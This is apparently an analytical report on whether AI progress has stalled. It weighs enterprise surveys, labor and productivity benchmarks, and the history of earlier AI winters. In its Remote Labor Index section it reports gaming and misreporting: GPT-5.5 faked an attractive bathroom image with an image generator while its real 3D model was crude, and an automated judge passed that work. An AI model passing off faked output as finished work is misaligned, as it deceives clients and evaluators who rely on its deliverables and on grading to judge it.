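McKinsey had 552 respondents who took part in both 2025 and 2026. If 10% of them changed their answer in each direction, the standard error of the change between years would be 1.9 percentage points. With two separate samples of 552, it would be about 2.9 points, and each sample would need almost 1,300 people to match the precision of the repeat group. In a footnote to its employment results, McKinsey says the repeat respondents gave the same picture as the full sample, but it hasn't published their answers about earnings separately. Companies that give up on AI may stop answering, so a survey that follows a fixed group has to report who dropped out.

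No existing survey meets all these conditions, but several have asked nearly the same thing twice.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company abandons most AI projects before production (S&P Global) | 17% (late 2023) | 42% (late 2024) |
| AI use cases in full production (ISG) | About 15% (2024) | 31% (2025) |
| AI has some effect on company earnings (McKinsey) | 39% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
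| High performers (McKinsey) | 6% (2025) | 6% (2026) |
| Scaling AI across the company (McKinsey) | 38% (2025) | 44% (2026) |
| EU businesses using AI (Eurostat) | 13.5% (2024) | 20.0% (2025) |

Only S&P Global's survey shows a sharp deterioration, a jump in abandoned projects between late 2023 and late 2024. Johnston (2025), in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, notes that this broke an earlier downward trend in failures. Frontier progress was speeding up at the time, so it would have been wrong to read the jump as a sign of a stall. S&P Global repeated the survey a year later, and Hanselman and Johnston (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases*, describe many projects stuck in limited use, though companies saw most projects as delivering value. They give no new figure for abandonment.

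The share of companies with higher earnings in McKinsey's results also stayed flat during a period of rapid progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That share can therefore stay flat even while models improve quickly.

For now, McKinsey's question about earnings is the most usable one. A test could count a share of 33% or lower reporting some effect on EBIT in its 2027 survey as a fall, and 41% or higher as a rise. A change of four points is more than twice the standard error. The test is void if McKinsey changes the question, as it did in 2026 when asking about AI's effects on costs and revenue within departments.

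Even a clear fall would be weak evidence of a stall. Suppose it happened in 25% of stalls and 15% of other periods, when a recession or a rise in AI prices might cause it. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.7, which would raise a 5% probability of a stall to roughly 8%. The fall would be much stronger evidence for the payoff claim.

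## Telling a model's limits from failures of integration

McKinsey's survey shows how many companies earn nothing from AI, but not why. Some of their projects fail because the model can't do the task. Others are integration failures, in which the model could have done the task but the company supplied incomplete data, gave it no access to the right software or had nobody to check the results. Only failures of the first kind are evidence about whether AI progress has stalled.

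A simple formula separates the two causes:

$$P(\text{success}) = m \times f$$

Here $m$ is the chance that the model can do the task when somebody sets it up well, and $f$ is the chance that the firm sets it up well. Suppose 20% of a firm's AI projects succeed. That rate fits both an excellent model in a badly organized firm ($m = 0.9$, $f = 0.22$) and a weak model in a well-organized firm ($m = 0.25$, $f = 0.8$). A perfect model would raise the success rate to 22% in the badly organized firm and to 80% in the well-organized one.

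Upgrading to a better model therefore helps show which case holds, although a gain is easier to interpret than a flat result. If success rises from 20% to 40% and nothing else at the firm has changed, $f$ must be at least 0.4, which rules out the badly organized firm. If success stays at 20%, the old model may already have been good enough, or the new one may be no better at this firm's tasks. A stall would look like the second case from inside a company, so blaming the managers for a flat result requires a separate estimate of $m$.

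They also need many projects. With 50 projects before the upgrade and 50 after it, the standard error of the difference between 20% and 40% is about 9 points, so a doubling is unlikely to be luck. With 10 before and 10 after, the standard error is 20 points, and the doubling could easily be luck.

### Five diagnostic tests

1. Change the model and keep the workflow. The firm repeats the same tasks with the same documents, instructions and reviewers. A large gain means that the old model was holding the project back.
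2. Keep the model and change the workflow, for instance by giving it access to customer records. A large gain means that the model could already do more than the firm was getting out of it.
3. Run the firm's own tasks under ideal conditions. Experts choose perhaps 100 past tasks, give the model complete information and a generous budget, and judge its work without knowing who or what produced it. The pass rate is a direct estimate of $m$.
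4. Compare firms that use the same model. If the best firms succeed with 60% of a certain kind of project and the typical firm with 20%, the model isn't the typical firm's main problem, provided that the projects are equally hard.
5. Follow one abandoned project through later generations of models. The firm keeps the inputs, the setup and the standard for accepting the work, and tries again with each new model. If a later model passes in the old setup, the original failure was a limit of the earlier model.

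Many firms probably have both problems. If 20% of a firm's projects succeed and the model passes 55% of its tasks under ideal conditions, $f$ is 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. Perfect integration would then raise the success rate to 55%, and a perfect model would raise it to 36%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the ideal-conditions test at Epoch AI by giving six models real tasks from the organization's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI's staff evaluate models for a living, so clumsy use is unlikely to explain the result. But a model can fall short of that standard and still be worth its price.

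### Freelance projects with no company around them

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) comes close to measuring $m$ for whole projects. It uses 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The index excludes projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, so an employer's messy records or slow approvals can't explain a failure.

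In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six of 240). The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes. A firm that had given such projects to an agent that month would have failed on about 97 in 100, however good its management.

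Scores then rose quickly. The 2026 results in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last four models, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
| --- | --- |
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
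| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the setup improved too. The original tests allowed $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also gave the agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent that criticized each draft until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The setup also made a difference in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 1.7% using typed commands and 0.8% operating a computer screen, although the gap was only two projects.

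Comparisons between models tested at about the same time show the model's contribution more clearly. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of tools, though with three times the budget. Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1, which is far more than chance would produce with 240 projects. If Anthropic tested both in the same setup, most of that gain came from the model.

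This is some of the best evidence that progress hasn't stalled on work a computer can't check, where the capability indexes are weakest. But Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost 59% of projects that came with a clear brief and all the necessary files, so better integration alone would not have prevented most of these failures. Companies can get higher success rates than this by choosing easier tasks and keeping people involved.

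The project also showed that the ideal-conditions test can mislead when an AI does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its average was about right. But the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which current agents do badly. A firm that let an AI grade its test might conclude that the model was fine and blame its own staff for the failures.

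### Programmers with and without AI

Most companies use AI to help employees with parts of their work, which the index doesn't measure but METR's trials with programmers do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Whether they could use AI was decided at random for each task. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

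The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, though they warn that it is only suggestive. The clearest limit of the models was unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The models also performed poorly on such large projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Two explanations concerned the developers, who used AI too optimistically and knew their code so well that they needed little help. The last was that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that builds up around a project. This could be a limit of the model or a failure of integration, since a better model might work out such knowledge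 from the code and a team can write it down.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect.

The returning developers come close to the test in which only the model changes, because they were doing similar work with newer models. Their shift from a slowdown to a probable speedup suggests that the AI tools of early 2025 caused much of the original slowdown. But their workflow had changed too, as many had switched to agents such as Claude Code, and they had also had more practice.

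METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the speedup for the whole sample at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. It uses assumptions chosen to favor large effects, to show how much the missing tasks might matter.

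Asking employees is easier than running a trial but much less reliable. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and, depending on how METR phrased the question, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can increase more than value because people also use AI for quick tasks that matter little, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. If a firm relies on its employees' impressions, it will probably overestimate $m$ and then look for an organizational reason why profits haven't risen.

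### More code but no more finished work

UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard of records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After a company introduced AI coding agents, its lines of code rose by an average of 30% and its requests to merge new code by 23%, but the rate at which it completed tasks and major features did not change significantly.

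Review had become the bottleneck. The time from submitting code to merging it rose by 49%, even though the companies assigned 14% more of their employees to reviewing. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, found a similar pattern among 22,000 developers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), individual gains persisted in that group, but review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster.

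This bottleneck looks partly like an integration failure, since the companies sped up writing code without redesigning the steps that follow. But the models' mistakes probably contribute too, because reviewers also demanded changes to nearly twice as large a share of the submissions. If the code had been as good as before, more of it would have meant more reviewing but not more corrections per submission. A more reliable model would therefore probably reduce the bottleneck even if the companies changed nothing.

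Some firms get much further with tools of this kind. *Vibe Coding* reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes a week that contain no human-written code, though people still review them. This shows that current models can do a lot of real work in a well-prepared company. But without knowing how many attempts failed, we can't calculate a success rate to compare with other firms.

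OpenAI knows its own models better than any customer does, so its internal results should contain fewer integration failures than most customers' results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's workflow presumably improved too, but it is hard to explain a doubling in seven months by better habits alone at a company that already used agents heavily. Agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

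### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology can lower a firm's productivity at first, because the firm has to reorganize its work before it benefits. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm takes 10 of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Then the 10 return, each of the 100 employees produces 15% more than before, and output reaches 115. A graph of productivity over time would look roughly like a J. Anyone who measured only the first year would report that AI had cut productivity by 10%.

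*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined). A method designed to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, but that estimate applies only to businesses that narrowly decided for or against adopting AI. Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity over the four years.

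Much of the early loss had little to do with how good the AI was. MIT Sloan quotes McElheran as saying that "AI isn't plug-and-play". Half-finished goods piled up while plants adjusted. At older plants, about half of the loss came from dropping structured management practices that had previously worked.

The growth figures cover only businesses that survived the dip, which makes the recovery look better than it was for adopters as a whole. McElheran and colleagues didn't know what year each plant adopted AI, so they couldn't tell when the losses turned into gains. The data also predate ChatGPT. An office that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't have to rearrange a production line, so its dip may well be shallower.

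The evidence for a J-curve with generative AI is much weaker. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports one for American banks, but it dates adoption by a bank's first mention of generative AI in its regulatory filings. The banks' relative return on assets dips before that quarter, which the paper attributes to preparatory investment, and then jumps by 0.4 percentage points during it. New software is unlikely to raise returns that much within weeks, and banks may be more willing to talk about AI when business is good.

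Companies can also use the J-curve as an excuse by describing any disappointing result as the dip. The timing of recoveries can help test that explanation. If integration is the problem, firms should recover after a similar number of months with AI, regardless of when they started. If the models are the problem, firms that started in different years should all improve soon after a better model comes out.

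### Small error rates in long tasks

A model that gets almost every step right can still fail at most long tasks. If a task has $n$ steps, each done correctly with probability $p$, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the model gets the whole task right with probability $p^n$.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
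| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, its success rate on a company's 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement looks like a small gain on a saturated test. Business results could therefore improve suddenly while the benchmark appeared to have stalled.

Checking can achieve the same improvement without a better model. If a reviewer catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, a model with 99% reliability produces the same results as an unchecked one with 99.9%. When an unchecked 100-step project fails, the cause is both the model's error and the firm's failure to catch it.

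The formula $m \times f$ also becomes less accurate here because it treats $f$ as a property of the firm. A more reliable model needs less checking, and a model that looks for missing documents by itself needs less preparation, so an upgrade can raise $f$ as well as $m$. With a perfect model, the badly organized firm might do considerably better than the formula's 22% maximum. So a large gain after an upgrade shows that the old model was a limit, but it doesn't show that the firm had organized its projects well.

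The assumption of independent, uncorrected errors is too pessimistic for much real work. If errors piled up, agents should do worse on longer projects. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. On OpenAI's research tasks, success was lower on the longer ones, as expected if errors compound. Length seems to matter more than the type of work when projects are alike, but less when they are very different.

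### The reasons companies give

Firms that sell help with organizational problems, such as Orgvue and Gartner, often say that these problems cause AI projects to fail. Companies that sell AI models also have an incentive to say so, since a customer who blames its own organization may keep paying for the model.

People with no commercial interest in the claim also support it. RAND's interviewees, who were experienced data scientists and engineers, mostly described organizational causes of failure, such as leaders who misunderstood the problem and companies that lacked suitable data. But they also mentioned projects that were too hard for AI, and engineers have reasons to blame management. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 American plants, in which the leading barriers to adopting AI were cost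 and the lack of an applicable use. These barriers explain why plants don't start projects, not why projects fail. A plant may also have no use for AI because the available AI can't do what the plant needs.

Many of the usual explanations are similarly ambiguous.

| Stated reason | As an integration failure | As a limit of the model | How to tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor data | The firm's records are incomplete | The model invents facts instead of reporting a gap | Repeat the task with complete records |
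| The tool doesn't learn | Nobody saves corrections where the model can read them | The model ignores or misapplies saved corrections | Save the corrections and repeat the task |
| Weak risk controls | Nobody is responsible for approving the output | Errors are too frequent or too hard to spot | Count the errors under ideal conditions |
| Rising costs | The firm uses an expensive model for easy work | Employees have to check everything | Measure checking time before and after an upgrade |

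The main obstacle named in NANDA's 2025 report was that most AI tools didn't retain feedback or adapt to their users. A company can partly make up for this by storing notes, but the lack of continual learning is a limit of the technology, even if it is counted as an integration problem in a survey. Press coverage nevertheless presented the report as evidence that the models were good enough and that companies were integrating them badly.

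Some companies have withdrawn AI products because of plain errors. In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after they produced false headlines, including one under the BBC's name that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple controlled the phone, the software and the model, and the task required no company records, so poor integration is a weak explanation. But the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, and a frontier model of the time would probably have made fewer such mistakes. McDonald's ended a trial of automated drive-through ordering with IBM in 2024 after customers posted videos of wildly wrong orders, but it had begun testing the technology before ChatGPT existed.

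These cases refute the claim that failures are always organizational. They don't show what share of failures the models cause, and neither involved a frontier model, so they aren't evidence that frontier progress has stalled.

Retrying failed projects would be more informative than asking why they failed. Researchers could collect 100 projects that companies abandoned in 2025 because of errors in the AI's work, and that a human expert can complete from the same files. They would give these projects to the best models of December 2026 and December 2027, with the same tools and budget, and have people judge the results. If ten projects changed from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass, the standard error of the change in the pass rate would be about 4.5 points, so a rise of less than 9 points could be chance.

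If the pass rate is well below 100% in 2026 and does not clearly rise in 2027, integration can't be the reason, because the files are sufficient and the setup hasn't changed. Assuming this result would occur in 80% of stalls and 20% of other periods, the likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise a 5% probability of a stall to about 17%. The 20% allows for the possibility that the remaining projects need skills that improve more slowly than others, such as an ear for music.

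## What came before the earlier AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Popular histories list two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s. They are the only past cases for testing whether business failures, changes of strategy and rival approaches give early warning of a stall. But a field can lose funding without its progress slowing, and historians disagree about whether AI as a whole lost funding in the 1970s.

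### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first large funding cuts hit machine translation. American agencies had paid for research on translating Russian scientific text since the mid-1950s, and in 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked an expert committee, ALPAC, to review it. *Language and Machines*, the committee's 1966 report, concluded that no machine could yet translate general scientific text and that none would soon.

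In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown University's machine translation project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human ones. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. There was also little demand. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month, so the business case would have been weak even if the machines had translated well.

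ALPAC also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration that were easier to read than the machine output of 1964, which made the field appear to have gone backwards. Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the demonstration system handled only a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later systems had to translate text they weren't prepared for. Nobody had tested both generations of systems on the same text, so the comparison can't show whether progress had stopped.

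Hutchins's dates show that this research was already in retreat in America before the report that people usually blame for ending it. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown got no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Still, Nelson (1967) found only a small number of American institutions working on machine translation soon after the report came out.

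Researchers had recognized the technical problem by then too. Victor Yngve of MIT wrote in 1964 that work on machine translation had come up against a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it properly. ALPAC therefore mostly confirmed what researchers and some funders already believed. Its chairman wanted the government to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic research in computational linguistics, more than the $2 million a year that, by ALPAC's count, the government had been spending on machine translation and related work.

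### The Lighthill report and a disputed winter

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) published his survey with replies from other scientists. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, mainly building robots, and doubted that AI was a coherent field without it.

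Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has 10 options at every step. It has to consider 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead and 10 billion to plan ten. A computer 1,000 times faster can plan only three steps further. This implies a ceiling on general-purpose search, which gains very little from more computing power. Lighthill observed that programs did well only when people built in detailed knowledge of the problem. He praised one such program, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements and later gave rise to the next AI boom.

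An overview published with the online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. But before the council asked Lighthill for his report, it was already worried that British AI wasn't delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society (2025), and the AI researchers at Edinburgh were quarreling over access to computers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent review at the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Either way, the report is poor independent evidence that research had stalled, because the council's doubts helped to produce it.

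American funding also tightened, partly for reasons unrelated to AI's results. During the Vietnam War, Congress limited military research funding to projects with a direct military use. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates it to 1969. The council's report adds that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to demand more tangible results, but that its funding for the three leading AI laboratories did not "even diminish much".

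From 1971, DARPA spent $3 million a year on systems meant to understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Five years later, a system called HARPY came close to the program's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test it, so some researchers and DARPA managers thought the program had failed, and DARPA dropped the planned second phase.

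Haigh argues against a winter in the 1970s by pointing to the field's growth. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh suspects that the idea of a winter comes from a few elite laboratories, whose researchers wrote the memoirs. An essay in Technology's Stories takes the more traditional view that a bust has followed every AI boom. The membership figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse, but they can't rule out a technical stall because they don't measure capabilities. The cuts to machine translation and to British AI were real. No comparable measure shows whether AI's capabilities as a whole grew more slowly in those years.

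### Expert systems, from XCON to the Lisp machines

An expert system applies rules that people wrote. To build one, a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, turned the answers into if-then rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change.

The showpiece expert system was XCON, which Carnegie Mellon developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment. It turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into a complete list of parts that would work together. The first version had 480 rules. Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Digital boasted XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were investing roughly $1 billion a year in expert systems, according to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026).

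The rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $150,000 a year each, including overheads, they would have cost less than $9 million, so XCON probably still paid for itself. But a company that saved $1 million a year with an expert system and needed ten such people to maintain it would have lost money. Most companies struggled to develop the necessary skills, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

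The failure of expert systems came largely from a limit of the technology, though a survey at the time might have called it an integration failure. The systems couldn't learn, so people had to rewrite the rules whenever products or practices changed. They were also brittle, giving unreliable answers to cases at the edge of what their rules covered. And some automated too little of a job to matter much. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's work, so automating it saved little time.

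Relational databases came out of similar laboratories at about the same time as expert systems and also reached the market through startups. But they became standard in business, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful software companies. A bad economy or a general reluctance to adopt new software therefore can't explain why expert systems failed.

The collapse of the Lisp machine market is weaker evidence. Most AI research used the programming language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run it quickly. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers, then overtook these machines and sold for much less. This would have ruined the makers of Lisp machines even if demand for expert systems had kept growing.

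Warnings had come several years earlier. At a 1984 conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale described a scenario in which DARPA's self-driving vehicles failed, every AI startup collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment wrote that expert systems had "several serious weaknesses" that only fundamental breakthroughs could overcome. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle, then moved its computing money towards high-performance computing. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed.

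Companies kept using expert systems long after researchers had lost interest. By 1989 the term had disappeared from paper titles at AAAI, the leading American AI conference. A sister conference for systems already in use began that year, and the word "expert" appeared in 15 of its 43 titles in 1990 and 1991. Apart from a dip in 1992, the word stayed common through 1994, appearing in 10 of 32 titles in 1993 and 1994, before falling to one of 17 in 1995. Someone who watched only what companies were deploying would have noticed the decline about seven years after DARPA's retreat.

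Haigh accepts that this second winter was real and describes it as a two-decade slump. His evidence is mostly about attention and prestige, such as how often books mention AI and who won computing's highest award. These measures exaggerate the decline if people continue the same work under another name. For example, Oracle and other companies built rules into ordinary databases, where few users would have thought of them as AI. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of 1980s AI startups, takes its title from this relabeling. The slump may also have been local, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose during the late 1980s and early 1990s.

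The vocabulary of speech recognition systems is a rough measure of capability. HARPY was built for a vocabulary of about 1,000 words in 1976. The startup Dragon Systems demonstrated continuous recognition of 5,000 words in 1990 and sold a product that recognized 23,000 in 1997. Vocabulary doubled about every six years before 1990 and about every three years afterwards, in the middle of the winter. The three systems worked under different conditions, and faster computers helped a lot. Even so, the figures suggest that progress in one important branch of AI sped up while expert systems were in decline.

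### The order of the signals

| Signal | First downturn | Second downturn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical limit | 1962–64: machine translations still need correction; Yngve describes the semantic barrier | 1984–85: McDermott and the Office of Technology Assessment give warnings |
| Company disappointment | About 1960: an internal IBM report opposes broad support for AI | Late 1980s: most companies can't keep up their expert systems |
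| Change of strategy | From 1965: researchers turn from general reasoning to detailed knowledge of one subject | 1986–90: researchers turn to machine learning and to reusing solutions from similar past cases |
| Loss of funding | 1962–75: translation projects close; 1973: Britain cuts back | End of 1987: DARPA drops its autonomous vehicle |
| Rise of another approach | About 1980: expert systems | 2012: neural networks |

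The clearest early signal of the second downturn came two or three years before DARPA pulled back, when insiders began to describe specific technical weaknesses. In machine translation, such doubts appeared at about the same time as the first funding cuts. In both cases, the famous events, such as the ALPAC report or the failure of AI companies, mostly confirmed what people in the field already knew, and the next successful approach arrived only after those events.

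Companies became disappointed with AI at different points in the sequence. IBM lost interest before the government did, but in the 1980s many companies were still installing expert systems when DARPA reduced its support. This supports treating enterprise results as a lagging signal.

Two downturns are too few to establish how reliably insiders' doubts signal one. If such doubts preceded both, the 95% confidence interval for how often they precede a downturn runs from 16% to 100%. Nobody has counted how often doubts were not followed by a downturn, as in the false alarm of 2024 and 2025. McDermott himself called the 1984 scenario unlikely.

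AI is also funded differently now. In the 1970s and 1980s, a few government agencies funded much of AI research, so a laboratory could close if one agency withdrew its support. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to figures Senator cites. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 85 times what companies invested in expert systems in 1985. A downturn today would probably start with investors or customers, and the earlier winters offer little evidence of how quickly it would spread.

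### Neural networks during the second winter

Neural networks, the approach that eventually succeeded, already existed in the 1980s, but most AI researchers had written them off. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest neural networks could not compute some elementary functions. In her popular 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed attempts to build learning programs from random networks in two sentences, writing that "none of them have met with any degree of success". A small community kept working on neural networks under names such as pattern recognition.

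A careful observer could have noticed some of their success during the winter. Lighthill had written in 1972 that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s banks began to use networks developed by Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs to read handwritten amounts on checks. Reading checks was only one narrow task, however.

Neural networks did not clearly count as a breakthrough until 2012, when they transformed computer vision, about 25 years after DARPA's retreat. In most of those years, no method would have passed a test that required it to win by a wide margin in two unrelated domains. Popularity was an even worse guide. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, was the dominant topic at the 1990 AAAI conference, and anyone looking for the successor to expert systems would probably have chosen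 it.
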